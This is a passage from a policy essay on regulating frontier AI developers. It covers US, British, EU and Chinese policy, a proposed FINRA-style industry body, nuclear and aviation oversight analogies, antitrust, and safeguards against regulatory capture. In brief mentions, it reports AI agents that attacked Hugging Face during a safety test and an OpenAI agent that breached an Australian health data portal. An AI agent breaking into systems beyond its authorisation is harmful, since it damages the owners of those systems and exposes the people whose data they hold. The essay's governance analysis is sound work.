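Several of the Force's leaders already have conflicting duties. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, is Director of National Intelligence. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the developers and may have to bring cases against companies the Force wants to succeed. Emil Michael runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, which buys the developers' models. Scott Kupor directs the federal personnel office and was previously a senior manager at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

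The Force must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under its charter, the Force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

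Clayton sees no conflict between leadership and safety. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because being first would help the United States deal with dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. He is right that a country that falls behind has less say over how anyone builds the most dangerous systems. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time to be careful. If the United States is eight months ahead and does no extra testing, its models are no safer than if the race were tied. The Force could show that it takes this seriously by naming a test result that would lead it to recommend a delay.

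Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The administration's recent record supports her objection. In June it shut off two models, in September it endorsed self-policing, and in October it declared incident reporting compulsory. This president or a later one could change course again without anyone's approval.

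### Altman's offer of a public share in OpenAI

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed giving 5 per cent of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* puts the value of the holding at $42.6 billion, based on the company's latest valuation. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. VandeHei and Allen write that the fund could pay returns directly to Americans, as Alaska does with its oil money.

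If AI makes a few companies enormously rich, a government stake in them would give people who own no shares some of the gains. But the government would then own part of companies whose products it may need to stop. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a government fund with 5 per cent of the company would lose about $4.3 billion.

The corporate tax already gives the government a claim on profits about four times as large as an AI fund's shares would. But a company that makes no profit pays little of that tax, and few voters notice when the revenue falls. A yearly payment from the fund would be much more visible, and people who had come to expect it might oppose a rule that reduced it. An independent manager and non-voting shares would keep officials from running the company but would not reduce this pressure from voters.

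Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wants other leading AI companies to give up similar stakes. If the government held shares in all of them, it would no longer have that reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic or Google, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers and from free open-weight models.

Altman discussed the idea with Lutnick, among others, around the time the government was holding back GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that he offered the shares in return for gentler treatment. But officials who decide whether a company can release a model should not also negotiate for a share in that company, because that is a conflict of interest whatever Altman intended.

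### Britain

Britain gained its influence over AI safety by persuading developers to cooperate. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work towards a shared understanding of the risks. Leading developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak saw no need to rush into regulation and had no plans for a specific AI law, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. China was not part of the testing agreement. Its delegates attended the first day, but Britain did not invite them to the second day's more sensitive meetings, according to Prothom Alo's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*.

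The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which calls for a ban on superintelligence, points out that the party had not introduced a bill more than a year later. The government's September 2026 update on AI still did not list one.

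The British government formed closer ties with AI developers in 2025. In February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which ministers said would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A July agreement with OpenAI covered public services, possible investment in British data centres, and the exchange of technical information with the institute. A minister who pressed OpenAI for more safety information would therefore risk upsetting a potential investor in the country.

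Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has taken a more urgent tone. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon advance faster than people can control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he was citing a letter from the institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. So the institute has continued its work on loss of control despite its change of name. But the letter is weak evidence of the institute's independence, because it supported the prime minister's message. A report that embarrassed the government over an AI system it had bought would be stronger evidence.

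Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
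4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes the United States, China and the EU. But the principles contain no capability threshold that would require someone to act, and no request to slow down. Governments would find such a vague compact easier to sign, and it would give them few specific commitments to break. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could supply some of the missing detail.

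Burnham also offers Britain as an "honest broker". Britain is less committed to winning the AI race than the United States or China, but it isn't neutral. Former minister Darren Jones told LBC (*Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*) that the institute gives Britain special access to American models, and that this is partly why the government wants to stay close to Washington. In September Burnham declined to join more than 20 countries in a call for global rules. British officials have threatened to legislate if developers do not reveal enough about new models. Such a law would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill, though a developer could respond by keeping its model out of Britain.

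### The European Union

The European Commission funds AI and also enforces the AI Act. Within its AI Office, some staff supervise the makers of general-purpose models and others promote AI research and innovation. Biber's theory of agencies with competing tasks suggests that promotion will take priority over enforcement.

In 2026 the European Commission and lawmakers gave way on timing. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It gave makers of products containing high-risk AI an extra year, until August 2028. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards they needed were late. The delay also suited the Commission, which wanted Europe to catch up in AI.

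The delay did not cover the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk, which are those on the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026. It has not had this power long enough to show how willing it is to use it.

So far the Commission has found it easier to be strict with frontier developers because nearly all of them are foreign. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American suspension of Fable and Mythos a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own. If the EU responds by funding a European frontier developer, its regulators may find it harder to be strict, because they will have to judge a company that European taxpayers want to succeed.

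### China

China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has some of the strictest controls on chatbots. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment includes close scrutiny of political content. The rules do not cover research on models not offered to the public, so they leave much of the danger from training or internal use unaddressed.

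A government that promotes AI can still regulate it strictly. Chinese officials enforce strict rules against speech that threatens the state, even though those rules slow companies down. A government may be equally strict about catastrophic risks once it believes they threaten its hold on power.

| Government | Stated policy | Spending | Enforcement on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead the world, and manage the risks | $8.9 billion for the Intel stake, plus military contracts and research | Voluntary review, and one suspension under export law |
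| Britain | Keep people in control, and grow the economy | £2 billion for its AI plan in 2025, and another £500 million in 2026 for testing and cyber defence | No specific law |
| European Union | Make AI trustworthy, and build European capacity | A planned €20 billion fund for gigafactories, partly private money | Binding duties, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| China | Lead by 2030, and keep AI under state control | A 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national AI fund, among others | Compulsory assessment before public release, mainly of content |

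The spending figures cover different periods and purposes, so they do not show who spends most. In the United States, private companies also spend far more on AI than the government does.

### Whether a state that races can lead an agreement

One view is that only the leading states can make an agreement work, because only they can promise to restrain the leading developers. More than 20 mostly European countries have called for binding rules, but according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, neither the United States nor China endorsed the call. Even if every supporter kept to such rules at home, most frontier models would be unaffected.

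This view overlooks some of the leverage that smaller states have. The EU can fine a foreign company or keep its product out of a market of about 450 million people. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But control over its market gives the EU little power over models that a company uses only internally, and the Dutch have usually tightened their export rules under American pressure. Smaller states can make an agreement harder to ignore, but they probably cannot replace the two largest.

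The opposing view is that a state in a race will propose whatever rules keep it ahead. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take control of atomic energy. Under this plan, named after its negotiator Bernard Baruch, the United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union believed the plan would stop its own programme before the Americans disarmed. It demanded that the United States give up its bombs first, and the negotiations failed.

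An American proposal to freeze AI capabilities would raise a similar suspicion, since a freeze would preserve the American lead. In 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and stressed sharing technology, which would help a country that is behind. Both governments could sincerely believe in rules that also serve their interests.

Rival governments have sometimes agreed on shared rules. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, so none of them had to stop developing nuclear weapons, and each could detect most violations from a distance. Limits on AI training would be much harder to agree on because they could change who is ahead and outsiders cannot easily check compliance. A promise to warn each other about accidents would avoid both problems.

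After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". They planned another exchange for November. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were still establishing the channel.

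In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would require both governments first to make their own companies report serious incidents and then to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Because the United States has no federal statute requiring every frontier developer to report such incidents, its offer to warn China covers incidents that American companies might not disclose to their own government.

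Timing will affect whether the recipient believes a warning. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and one in ten such break-ins is deliberate. If the Americans call it an accident only after China has discovered it, the chance that it was deliberate remains 10 per cent, because a deliberate attacker would say the same. Now suppose the Americans would give early warning of 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. If they warn China before it notices the break-in, the chance that it was deliberate falls to about 1 per cent. A channel that carried only late explanations would do little to calm a crisis.

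Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the United States and China can manage. He believes America is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. The agreement also leaves out all other countries. VOA notes that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a channel between the US and China would not have warned the Australian government.

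The dialogue suggests that states racing to develop AI can lead on safety measures that don't change who is ahead, but it offers no evidence yet that they can lead on slowing down. A proposal to slow down would be easier to believe if it required a sacrifice from the state making it. For example, the United States could offer to let foreign inspectors check its own developers' training runs before asking China to do the same.

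## Ways to use developers' expertise without giving them control

Regulators need developers' knowledge, but they can get it without letting developers decide what the rules require or whether a company has broken them. Much depends on who writes the rules, pays for the work, inspects the companies and punishes violations. The table compares three ways of dividing these jobs.

| | Industry body alone | Industry body under a public regulator | Public agency with its own experts |
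|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The member companies | The body, but the regulator can reject or change them | The agency, within limits set by the legislature |
| Who pays? | Members, who can leave | Members, who must belong in order to do business | Taxpayers, or companies through a compulsory levy |
| Who inspects? | The body's staff or other members | The body, and the regulator inspects the body | The agency |
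| Who punishes? | The body, at most by expelling a member | The body, and the regulator hears appeals | The agency or a court |
| Example | The Frontier Model Forum, a safety group funded by developers | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | Australia's planned AI regulator |

The developers disagree about which is best. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in July Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block models from the agency's first day, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Australia's plan is closer to Amodei's. Its government announced on 10 November that a new regulator would enforce safety rules on frontier developers, with technical expertise from the country's AI Safety Institute. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there is no draft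 law yet, so nobody knows which companies the rules would cover.

### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known plan for an industry body under a public regulator is Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. His proposed AI body would work in stages and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees brokers.

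1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class", and update them regularly.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, working with federal agencies where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
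5. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Industry would provide most of its money and independent experts would hold most of its board seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the watchdog to write its own tests later and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

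The plan leaves open who decides whether the tests have proved effective. If a body funded by developers makes that decision, developers could keep the voluntary stage going for years. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. Reliability standards for American power companies stayed voluntary for decades. The companies set up a council to write them in 1968, after a large blackout, and Congress made such standards enforceable only in 2005, two years after another blackout cut off about 50 million people. A law could avoid a similar delay by setting a date on which testing becomes compulsory unless the regulator explains publicly why the tests are not ready.

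Reviewing models before release would also miss some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own safety tests, so a review of finished models would not have stopped them. The body would also need authority over training and internal use.

### Why FINRA has power over brokers

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law makes this possible, and generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. The SEC also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its punishments and can remove its officers.

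In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would otherwise have the final say over who may work in an industry. A private AI body that could keep models off the market would face the same objection if no agency could overrule it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, as well as standards written by the industry. Nearly a century of securities law defines fraud and sets out what brokers must disclose and what they owe their customers. No comparable federal law covers frontier AI. Kahn reports that the Trump administration considered putting an AI body under the SEC, but the SEC's authority comes from securities laws. Without a new statute, the SEC would have little basis for punishing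 a developer that released a dangerous model.

### How well FINRA has worked

The evidence on FINRA's performance is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found work at other firms in the industry. This suggests that FINRA, which had the power to ban people, was too lenient. However, the researchers could only do the study because FINRA makes advisers' disciplinary records public.

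Kahn describes a more direct failure at FINRA, which gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises firms that bring securities lawsuits, used public records to identify at least 13 brokerages it thought should have been labeled. SLCG has its own reasons to find fault, but others can check its count. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than comply. If complying costs a firm $10 million a year and breaking the rule brings a $5 million fine every five years, the firm saves $9 million a year by breaking it.

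On the other hand, an industry body can afford to inspect more often. SEC staff reported in 2011 that investment advisers, which the SEC oversees without FINRA's help, could expect an examination less than once every 11 years, while FINRA and the SEC together were examining about half of all brokerages every year. A public agency is also not necessarily more vigilant, since the SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings.

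This evidence shows that a regulator's oversight of an industry body does not guarantee strict enforcement, but it doesn't show how brokers would behave if a public agency did FINRA's job with the same budget.

### Too weak or too restrictive

A FINRA for AI would probably be weaker than the original. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so losing one would barely affect it. An AI body might have only five members, each supplying a large part of its budget and knowledge, and it would have trouble doing its work if one of them refused to cooperate.

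Others think the body Hassabis proposes would have too much power. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan in July but turned against industry-linked testing in August. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that critics fear the plan would give Washington an easier way to switch models off. It also points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body could make Chinese developers submit their models.

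Competitors have more reason to worry about who writes the standards. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, faced new competition from plastic conduit. A private association was about to approve the plastic version in its model building code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this tactic was not immune from antitrust law, but the plastic company had been in court for years by then.

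A similar vote in AI could exclude open-weight models, perhaps by requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. Hassabis would put representatives of open-source developers on the board, but a few seats would not have stopped the steel companies. A public regulator should be able to strike down a standard that burdens rivals more than the danger justifies.

Hassabis's proposal also wouldn't exempt every start-up. Its exemption covers models below the frontier, whoever makes them, while Anthropic's framework is based on a developer's revenue and research spending. A small company that built an exceptionally capable model would therefore have to submit it under Hassabis's proposal. That is better for safety, but the body would have to give small companies free testing and a quick decision, or the 30 days could hurt them far more than they would hurt Google.

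### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies have run a stricter industry body than most. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. It grades the plants and shows the grades to the heads of all member companies, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

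INPO's members have good reason to care about one another's safety. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. As of 2024, each owner could owe about $158 million per reactor, for an industry total of roughly $15 billion. A bad accident could also lead the public to demand that every plant close. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

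The typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

INPO has also needed the NRC's help. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but too little changed. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's peer pressure depends on the public regulator being able to step in. Even together, INPO and the NRC can miss a danger, as they did with the acid damage at Davis-Besse.

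Congress could make AI developers share losses in the same way. For example, it could require five developers to pay up to $2 billion each towards damage that exceeded the responsible company's insurance. Each developer could then lose up to $2 billion if a rival took too few precautions, so it would want inspectors to be strict with the others. This would do more to align the companies' interests with the public's than another promise would, though $10 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

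An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for a competitor. When INPO began, most nuclear companies were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could show each other how they ran their plants. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers couldn't inspect Anthropic without learning things that would help OpenAI. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which encourages members to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge them.

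### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing selected these employees and they reported to its managers. An FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who did this work.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing gave the software much more power over the aircraft. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. The agency therefore left the software out of a key report on pilot training. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before both 737 MAX crashes.

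A House committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that the delegation system had also failed. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees doing the FAA's work perceived potential undue pressure. They had expertise the FAA lacked, but the company they were checking controlled their careers.

INPO's members would suffer if its inspectors missed a problem, whereas Boeing would suffer, at least in the short run, if its own inspectors found one. Boeing also had a great deal to lose from a crash, and did lose it, but that loss was uncertain and years away, while a late aircraft cost the company money immediately.

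After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but under tighter rules. A law passed in December 2020 made the FAA approve the people a company selects to do this work, restricted delegation for new safety-critical features, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere. An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way. It might let developers run routine tests on a small update, while its own staff examined any model with a new dangerous capability. It would need enough staff to notice when a developer had described a major change as a small one.

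### What developers may agree with one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share good safety practice. Amazon and Meta joined later, and xAI is the only major American developer outside it, according to TechCentral. The Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but the Forum can't make a member act on a warning.

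Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a stronger body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The talks began before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the talks three days after his call. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

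This body would lack the government oversight that gives FINRA its power. The companies had first wanted a federally supervised one. A draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Those standards could become the starting point for a later law, as the companies' safety frameworks did in California.

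The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for reporting incidents, explain how to carry out earlier voluntary promises, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they had not specified any enforcement powers.

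Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, though some of those listed had not yet been approached. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would be advising a body that certifies organisations like her own, and Christiano would be advising one that sets standards for OpenAI. They could give technical evidence without taking part in decisions about certification or standards.

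Any such body has to deal with antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court ruled that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who agreed to release models more slowly might have to make a very similar argument.

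Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. It suggests that the White House Accord, under which companies will meet regularly to set standards, might serve as the waiver. That seems doubtful, because a voluntary accord cannot change the antitrust statutes. The federal government could decline to bring a case, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

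Officials from both parties doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The same reasoning should cover a warning about a flaw in a model, but according to Mondaq it may not cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

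| Arrangement | Coordination it would allow | What it would leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing research, good practice and warnings | What happens when a member ignores a warning |
| Planned standards authority | Common tests, incident reports and certified auditors | Whether a standard that delays or excludes a rival is legal |
| Meetings under the Accord | Discussing standards and best practices | Whether private plaintiffs could challenge an agreement |
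| Narrow exemption by statute | Whatever Congress lists, possibly including a shared delay | How to stop talks about safety from covering prices or market shares |

A public regulator could remove much of the need for an antitrust exemption. If each developer separately gave an agency its test results, and the agency ordered all of them to wait, competitors would not have to agree on anything. An industry body under close public supervision can also gain some protection from antitrust law, but that protection can shelter a cartel if the supervisor does not use its power. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them. Investors had paid fixed commissions for generations before the SEC abolished them that year.

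If Congress does grant an exemption, it should cover only named safety measures. Congress should require that a government official attend the meetings and that the minutes be published, except for dangerous technical details. The exemption should expire after two or three years unless Congress renews it.

### Safeguards against influence

Even a well-designed regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees. Several further safeguards address particular ways in which this happens.

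| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Published drafts and meetings | A company inserts a clause that nobody else has read | Officials publish any text a company sends them and a list of meetings |
| Limits on changing sides | Officials favour a past or future employer | Officials stay out of cases involving a recent employer, and wait before joining a developer |
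| Public-interest groups | The regulator and a company make a private deal | An outside group sees the evidence and takes part in the talks |
| Whistleblower protection | A company hides what its staff know | Any worker can report a danger, and can sue if punished |
| Public technical staff | The regulator has to believe what it is told | The agency runs its own tests and has its own computing power |

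Anthropic's draft bill shows how much difference publication can make. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, within four days of the first report of the leak, Anthropic had promised to revise the text. But critics could object only because somebody leaked it. A publication rule would not cover lobbyists' private conversations, but it would cover the wording, which is what ends up in the law.

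Limits on moving between companies and the regulator are harder to get right because there are so few experts. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would leave few people who understand how to train a frontier model. A more sensible rule would make new officials sell their shares and, for two years, stay out of cases involving a former employer. For a year after senior bank examiners leave their jobs, American law already bars them from working for a bank they supervised, and AI examiners could follow the same rule.

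In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving outside groups a formal role to address a dilemma. A regulator that works closely with a company can learn more and solve problems faster than an adversarial one, but it is also easier to capture. Their proposal, tripartism, gives a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator fails to act. A company then gains less by winning over an official, because the group can expose the deal or enforce the law itself.

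In June, when the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5, such a group could have read the test results and objected to any weak conditions. It might also have told the public if the department's fears were exaggerated. But the group would have seen details of how to defeat the model's safeguards, so its representatives would need security clearance and should face penalties for leaks.

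A group can be captured too, or be so committed to its cause that it blocks reasonable compromises. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the position contestable, so that other groups can compete for it. For AI, a legislature might give one seat to a safety group and another to a group representing small developers or users, since the two would notice different faults.

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped in May 2024 after journalists revealed the practice. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers and require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A Utah bill would have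 gone further by giving whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

The prospect of losing money can also deter employees from reporting safety problems. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties in large cases. If an AI regulator copied this but could fine a company only $1 million, as in California, the reward would be at most $300,000. An engineer who expected to lose $2 million in unvested shares would be much better off keeping quiet. Rewards would therefore have to come from a separate fund or from much larger fines.

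Technical staff in government make all the other safeguards more useful, because someone has to understand the drafts, whistleblower reports and test results. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every nuclear plant and normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An AI regulator could do the same at the leading developers, and its inspectors would have the legal authority that METR's embedded evaluators lack.

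### Paying for a regulator with a levy

A small levy on developers would raise a lot of money for expert staff and computing power. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic alone would have slightly more than $65 billion of revenue in a year, and a 0.1 per cent levy on that would raise about $65 million.

The levy on one company would raise $65 million, six and a half times the up to $10 million that Congress set aside for the American institute, now CAISI, in the 2024 budget. Britain's institute has had about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year, and the levy would cover about three-quarters of that, not counting the extra money for testing and cyber defence that Britain announced in 2026. With $65 million, a regulator could employ 100 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, and have $25 million left for computing. That would be a serious testing team, although the regulator would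 be small next to FINRA, which spends more than $1 billion a year.

Raising the same $65 million through voluntary fees would make the regulator more vulnerable to pressure from developers. Suppose one developer provides half of the budget and the regulator is about to publish a damaging report on that developer's newest model. The developer could withdraw its $32.5 million, and the regulator might have to dismiss half its staff. If the law set the amount instead, the developer would owe the money whatever the report contained. It could still lobby Congress to lower the levy, but it would have to do so in public and persuade a majority.

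A levy on revenue increases the regulator's income when AI companies sell more, which creates a mild form of the conflict of interest that comes from combining promotion with regulation. Congress can avoid this by setting the regulator's budget first and then dividing the cost among the companies. It already sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget and requires the agency to recover nearly all of it from the companies it oversees.

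If a fixed budget of $65 million were split in proportion to sales, three developers with sales of $65 billion, $45 billion and $20 billion would pay $32.5 million, $22.5 million and $10 million. If all three doubled their sales, each would pay the same and the regulator would gain nothing. The money should also go into a central fund, which could pay the outside auditors that the regulator assigns to each developer.
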